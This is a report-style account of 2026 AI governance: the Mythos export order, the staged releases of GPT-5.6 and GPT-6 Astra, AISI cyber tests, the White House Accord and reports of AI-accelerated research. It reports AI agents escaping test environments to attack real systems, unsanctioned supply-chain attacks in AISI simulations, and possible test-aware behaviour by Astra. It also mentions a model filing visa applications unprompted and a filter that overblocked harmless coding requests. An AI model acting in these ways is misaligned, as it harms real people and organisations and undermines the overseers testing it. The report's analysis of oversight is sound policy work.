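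Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by warning so loudly about Mythos. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote, "Eventually a government takes you at your word." In a post copied in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), Sacks similarly argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked for it to be regulated.

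Anthropic's warnings made the order easier to defend. But AISI's tests in April had shown that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic could have avoided this only by keeping quiet about a real danger. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order might make developers less open with the government. It might also make them reluctant to let business partners test their models, since the report that led to the shutdown came from an investor.

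The order strengthened the case in other countries for spending on domestic AI. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described it as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

The order's effect on Anthropic's value is hard to measure because the company had no listed shares. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology companies and for anyone expecting very rapid adoption of AI.

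### What Anthropic gave in return

The department loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

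Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

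Anthropic said that under the arrangement it would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Much of this expanded existing work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

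The company also trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but the filter wrongly blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

It is unclear which of these changes persuaded the department. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The word "approve" is revealing because the administration's executive order had described a voluntary process.

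### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the government asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

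*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and received their feedback. The company called its participation voluntary, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept useful tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and that the company planned to release it generally on 9 July.

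A voluntary request is hard to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. OpenAI may have cooperated anyway, since a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. But another person told Axios that the order against Anthropic had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now risk defying the White House. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who objected that this informal system had no published criteria and no way to appeal. Officials could therefore treat competing companies differently without having to explain why.

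The request to OpenAI was less disruptive than the order against Anthropic. Officials had seen what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch, and the general release was due only 13 days after the limited one. Customers had to wait for a new model but didn't lose one they were already using.

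## GPT-6 Astra and the safety alarm of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Governments had plenty of warning, because the company had announced 27 days earlier that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. The following weeks still brought unusually loud public alarm about AI, a call from 21 countries for compulsory testing, and a safety agreement between President Trump and the leading companies, though much of this had little to do with Astra.

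### A testing framework the public could not read

By 3 August, White House cybersecurity officials had reportedly finished outlining the voluntary testing system that Trump ordered in June because of Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others were due to review a draft with the Office of the National Cyber Director the next day. The order had set a deadline of 1 August.

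The White House had not said how companies would submit models, how officials would test them or what would happen after a bad result. Trump reportedly wanted companies to hand over their models 30 days before a public release. A fixed 30-day period would be stricter than the June order, which set 30 days as the maximum, but counting back from the public release would let testing start later.

The framework was still secret on 9 September, six days after Astra's launch. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other groups asked Trump to publish it. The signatories included the progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted the standards and the process made public,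 partly so that Congress could use them in writing a law. They also objected that a framework shown only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. That objection is hard to answer, because a small company can't prepare for a test when only its competitors have seen the rules.

### Agents outside their test environments

Several AI agents had already broken into real computer systems that summer while taking hacking tests. OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but by mistake the models did have access.

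AISI had its own incident while running two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. Across 122 runs, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Agents targeted real people and organisations in ten runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It is uncertain how far the models understood that their targets were real.

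The AI Security Institute, a government body whose testing skills other countries had envied, had accidentally let models loose on the public. It published an account of the incident and, on 1 October, reported on changes to its security. It then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### OpenAI slows down twice

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring.

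The second reason was Astra's ability. On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for the model, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model earns this rating if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems;
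- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, the White House had needed to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

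Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld a finished model, Mythos Preview, for similar reasons in April, but OpenAI also slowed the development of an unfinished one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

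That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws while completing it. With human experts directing it, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

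Irregular, an outside tester, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other filters behind the model for requests it did not refuse. Because the federal framework was secret, outsiders could not tell what standard, if any, American officials had applied before the launch.

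### A launch in stages

OpenAI first released Astra to customers of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that OpenAI planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its other products within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities at first. A few days gives defenders very little time to patch anything, so this restriction probably mattered more than giving Daybreak customers the model first.

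OpenAI also promised Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits to help government agencies, utilities and other essential services improve their security. The credits cost OpenAI less than $1 billion because it sets the price of its own models, but they gave small utilities help that the June executive order had barely funded.

Google restricted the release of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, that autumn. By then, the three leading American developers had each limited access to a powerful model at least once in 2026.

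### What AISI found in September

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would repeat the summer's misconduct. It asked Astra only to complete a hacking test and watched for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI did not publish the results until 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

This time AISI used another AI model to simulate the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person. It also switched off the filters that would normally block such behaviour. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It took unauthorised action more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

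OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company had recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI was working hard to prevent a repeat of that incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning the general rule. Or it may have behaved differently in AISI's environment because it suspected that the environment was simulated. Either way, a government that relied on OpenAI's test would have thought Astra safer in this respect than AISI found it to be.

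### The December test

On 1 December, AISI published a harder test of how well OpenAI's models could attack when told to. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had strong security controls and no planted way in, unlike the one that Mythos Preview had beaten in April.

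| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that rate is far higher than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on an easier network.

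AISI had again turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect what public users can do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. These conditions make the result less alarming for a well-staffed bank than for a small company whose network nobody monitors.

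AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If a test that takes five months to build fails on first use, AISI will struggle to keep measuring how much each new model improves. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. British officials therefore knew about this ability roughly when customers got the model, about two weeks before the public did.

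### A resignation, and two calls for a slowdown

The political alarm began within about a week of Astra's launch, when the safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Other current and former employees of the leading developers gave similar warnings. According to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), these warnings dominated the global news for a week.

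Better-known people had said much the same for years with less effect. Kahn, drawing on a colleague's reporting, attributes the difference mainly to the Hugging Face incident and other "rogue AI" stories, and to people's own experience with AI agents. The timing probably helped too, because Anthropic was about to go public and OpenAI was moving toward it.

On 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he favoured coordinating an industry-wide slowdown with rivals and hinted that talks had already begun. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for leading developers in democratic countries to coordinate a slowdown or pause, and for those countries to seek an international arrangement. He also promised independent evaluators a permanent place in Anthropic's offices and named the non-profit METR as his preferred partner.

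A slowdown by one company mostly helps its competitors, so Amodei and Altman both wanted a joint slowdown. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei said that some coordination would need an antitrust exemption from the government, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported that month. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law requires proof of an agreement, and executives who separately say they want the same thing have not necessarily made one. Altman's hint about talks could help the subscribers' case more than anything in the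 public appeals.

The case may discourage cooperation even if the subscribers lose, since company lawyers tend to advise silence during a lawsuit. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing information about dangerous flaws, but it would be a weak basis for jointly delaying products, a proposal that OpenAI revived in a different form at the end of November.

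### Twenty-one countries ask for compulsory tests

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out their three requests:

1. Companies should have to test models before launch, and qualified outside experts should get enough access to assess the risks.
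2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get trustworthy evaluations.
3. UN members should consider creating an international body to set standards, check compliance and call countries together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

The signatories included German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore. Several had spent the spring and summer waiting for access to Mythos. A right to "sufficient access" for outside experts would have helped them then, and the requested evaluations in every region would help countries without an institute like AISI.

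The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, and Britain has the most experienced testers. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so he may have been keeping room to negotiate.

The statement created no obligations. It is also hard to reconcile with another text that some of the same governments accepted in 2026. All G20 members, including Germany, Canada and Australia, endorsed American-backed principles that encourage light regulation and advise against creating new regulatory agencies. The principles were not binding either, so governments could support both documents.

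### What the Accord commits companies to

Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the accord's title does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

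The Accord does not legally bind the companies to anything (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had accepted deadlines for some of the promises.

| Subject | What the companies promised | Deadline | Legal duty? |
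|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls and monitoring for frontier models, including protection against unintended access to other systems | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | No |
| Safety staff | An internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | No |
| Audits | Independent audits by outside firms | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No |
| Board oversight | Company boards oversee the safety work | None reported | No |

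The separate August framework, also voluntary, still covered government testing before release. The reported terms set no limits on how capable models could be or how fast companies could develop them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Accord is another case of investment and safety measures being announced together.

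The Accord goes further than the promises the Biden administration obtained in July 2023, because an outside auditor can notice when a company is not doing what it said it would. But the usefulness of the audits depends largely on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings. The Accord could also have some legal effect that its signatories did not emphasise, because a company that breaks a public promise may face claims that it deceived customers or investors. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the Accord leaves room for federal legislation later.

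Some binding rules already existed elsewhere. The European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models from 2 August. Kahn reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law with its Astra releases.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names the task force's four leaders as Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord.

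The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models and accountability for them. Including biology improves on the June order, whose testing covered only cyber abilities. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and failures of safeguards. The leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not specify a penalty, but after the June order against Anthropic, no company could assume there would be none. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In October, companies did not know how officials would react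 to reports of such cases, and they will be more willing to report quickly if they know this in advance.

### How much of this did Astra cause?

Astra can't have caused the August framework. Officials had finished the outline before OpenAI announced its concerns about the model.

Astra's test results explain its delayed release and the stricter controls on it, but not the two-week halt in training. In its 18 August statement, OpenAI cited both the results and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the overall slowdown.

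The evidence suggests that governments in September were reacting mostly to the incidents and the resignations. The 21 countries cited warnings from scientists and executives, as well as AI systems that had escaped tests and entered real systems without permission. The Accord's protection against unintended access and the task force's reporting system both address the same problem. A response to Astra's hacking ability alone would more likely have focused on who could use the model and how quickly defenders could patch their software, as the response to Mythos did.

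The dates are less helpful, because the Accord came 26 days after Astra's launch but also less than three weeks after the resignations began to dominate the news. If OpenAI had quietly shelved Astra in August, Coxon could still have resigned, reporters would still have had the Hugging Face story, the White House would still have faced pressure to act, and the text of the Accord might have been nearly identical.

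Astra probably made the warnings more believable. A researcher who said that developers were taking dangerous risks was harder to dismiss when OpenAI had just given its own product the highest risk rating it had ever used. The incidents also depended on capability, since weaker models could not have broken into anyone's systems. The clearest direct effects of Astra-class models were narrower: OpenAI's own restrictions, AISI's tests and the NCSC's warning in December.

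### Investors kept their plans

An event study of Astra would be difficult because OpenAI had no listed shares and released the news in stages, on 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September. Shareholders in its partners or rivals could adjust gradually, and other AI news arrived almost daily.

The companies' fundraising decisions are more informative. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns about the latest models. He also hinted that the business was not ready, so safety may have been the more attractive of two reasons to give. He said he would have no difficulty telling investors that a safety decision had cost them money, because OpenAI had warned them of that possibility when they invested.

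Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, about six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Fortune reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft kept their plans to spend far more in 2026 than in 2025. A company can support a joint slowdown and still buy computers in case nobody agrees to one, but the more it has committed to spend, the more a slowdown would cost its shareholders.

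## Reports of AI speeding up AI research, November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Later that month, OpenAI published signs of its own speed-up. Governments had no new product to test, so they had to use the companies' internal figures to judge whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, was close.

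Similar reports had appeared before. On 6 September, OpenAI said that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The November reports caused more alarm, probably because an outside group had now seen some of the evidence. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued on its current path.

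### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the models may be improving more slowly at messier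 work.

METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, though AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have had the same jump a year later. If so, its progress could continue at the new rate without speeding up again. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding does not show what caused the first jump.

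Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

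### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to do things such as solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

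Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call $L$ the log-perplexity. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%, because $e^{-0.99} \approx 0.37$. With a loss of 0.76, the average is about 47%.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on text from its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expected further transformative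 abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He also thought a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. More computing power alone should not produce this acceleration, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

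The figures do not show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. In spring 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed an old problem, applied a backlog of human discoveries and used computing power it already had. The data fit this well, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart.

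The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. This change could make progress before 2026 look too slow, but it came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall ability. The loss figures are better evidence on whether pretraining itself is still improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that it was.

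### Google reports no speed-up, then credits one

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

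In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Conditions may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely to mean any AI help with research. AI can do a lot of useful work on a new model without speeding up the company's overall progress, especially if other sources of progress are slowing down.

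### What a government could check

Testing released models is a poor way for an outside government to detect acceleration inside a company. The most capable models may still be unreleased, and METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that interpretation much less plausible.

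With access to the companies, officials could check more. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, proposes that outsiders measure three things:

- *Progress.* Testers could run each company's pretrained models on the same secret text. If they calculated the loss per character, differences in how companies divide text into tokens would not distort the comparison.
- *Automation of research.* Company logs could show who wrote code and ran experiments, people or AI agents. But a count of agents' working days does not show how much useful research they did.
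- *Use of computing power.* Data-centre records could show how much went to research, training and customers. This is probably the easiest of the three to verify, because the equipment is physical and somebody pays for it.

None of these measurements would show how fast Anthropic would have improved without AI assistance. Even with excellent access, METR had to guess at this. Congress could at least see what METR saw. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea.

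### Most of the responses had already begun

By early December, no government was known to have passed a law in response to the reports.

| Response in November | Under way before 5 November? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| California's plan for caps and shutdown orders | Yes, since September | Recommendations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Yes, since at least July | Proposed federal law |
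| SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Proposed federal law |
| Calls in Congress to ban recursive self-improvement | Partly; a bill to ban superintelligence dates from September | Proposals |
| Trump–Xi talks on AI | Yes, since September | Spoken understandings |
| Essay in *Qiushi* | Unclear | Party commentary, not law |

California's proposals are the most ambitious. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on them in September because of alarm over rogue AI incidents. He revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch". He released the recommendations on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) summarises them. The state would require independent tests during training, development and deployment, and could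 order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The governor's release cited the incidents and growing concern about AI building new AI. METR's report, released 13 days earlier, may therefore have given the cap more prominence, but it did not start the project. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations then.

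It is unclear what a cap would cover. The release describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A cap based on that definition might not apply to anything reported in November, because human researchers were still in charge at Anthropic and OpenAI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a broader definition would cover a coding agent that improves a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Developers already use agents for ordinary programming, so a ban on all such help would affect most of their work.

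Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the uniform national requirements it would set for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. One of its Democratic sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a revised version on 19 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk and sets a federal "floor". A floor would normally leave California free to adopt stricter rules. The new risk category looks like a response to that autumn's concerns, very possibly including METR's report.

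Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy announced the SAFE AI Act the same day. They had probably started writing the bipartisan bill before METR published, since two weeks is very little time to draft one. Other members of Congress were calling for bans on recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Hashim thought the chances of a federal law within a few months were poor but "far from zero", and put more hope in the states.

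Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The talks continued diplomacy from September, when the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. There is no good evidence that the November reports of AI speeding up AI research changed what the leaders said.

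*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, addressed the subject more directly in a November essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay also said frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints, which fits the summer's incidents better than it fits METR's estimate. On 3 November, two days before METR's report, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation.

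### Companies propose their own limits

Pachocki suggested using loss to pace development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would each adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman linked the idea to the standards that companies had promised to develop under the White House Accord.

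On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change as safeguards improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The proposal did not bind OpenAI or anyone else.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection matters for safety as well as speed, since reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also develop better training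 methods while waiting for the limit to rise, then advance quickly once it did.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tried to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

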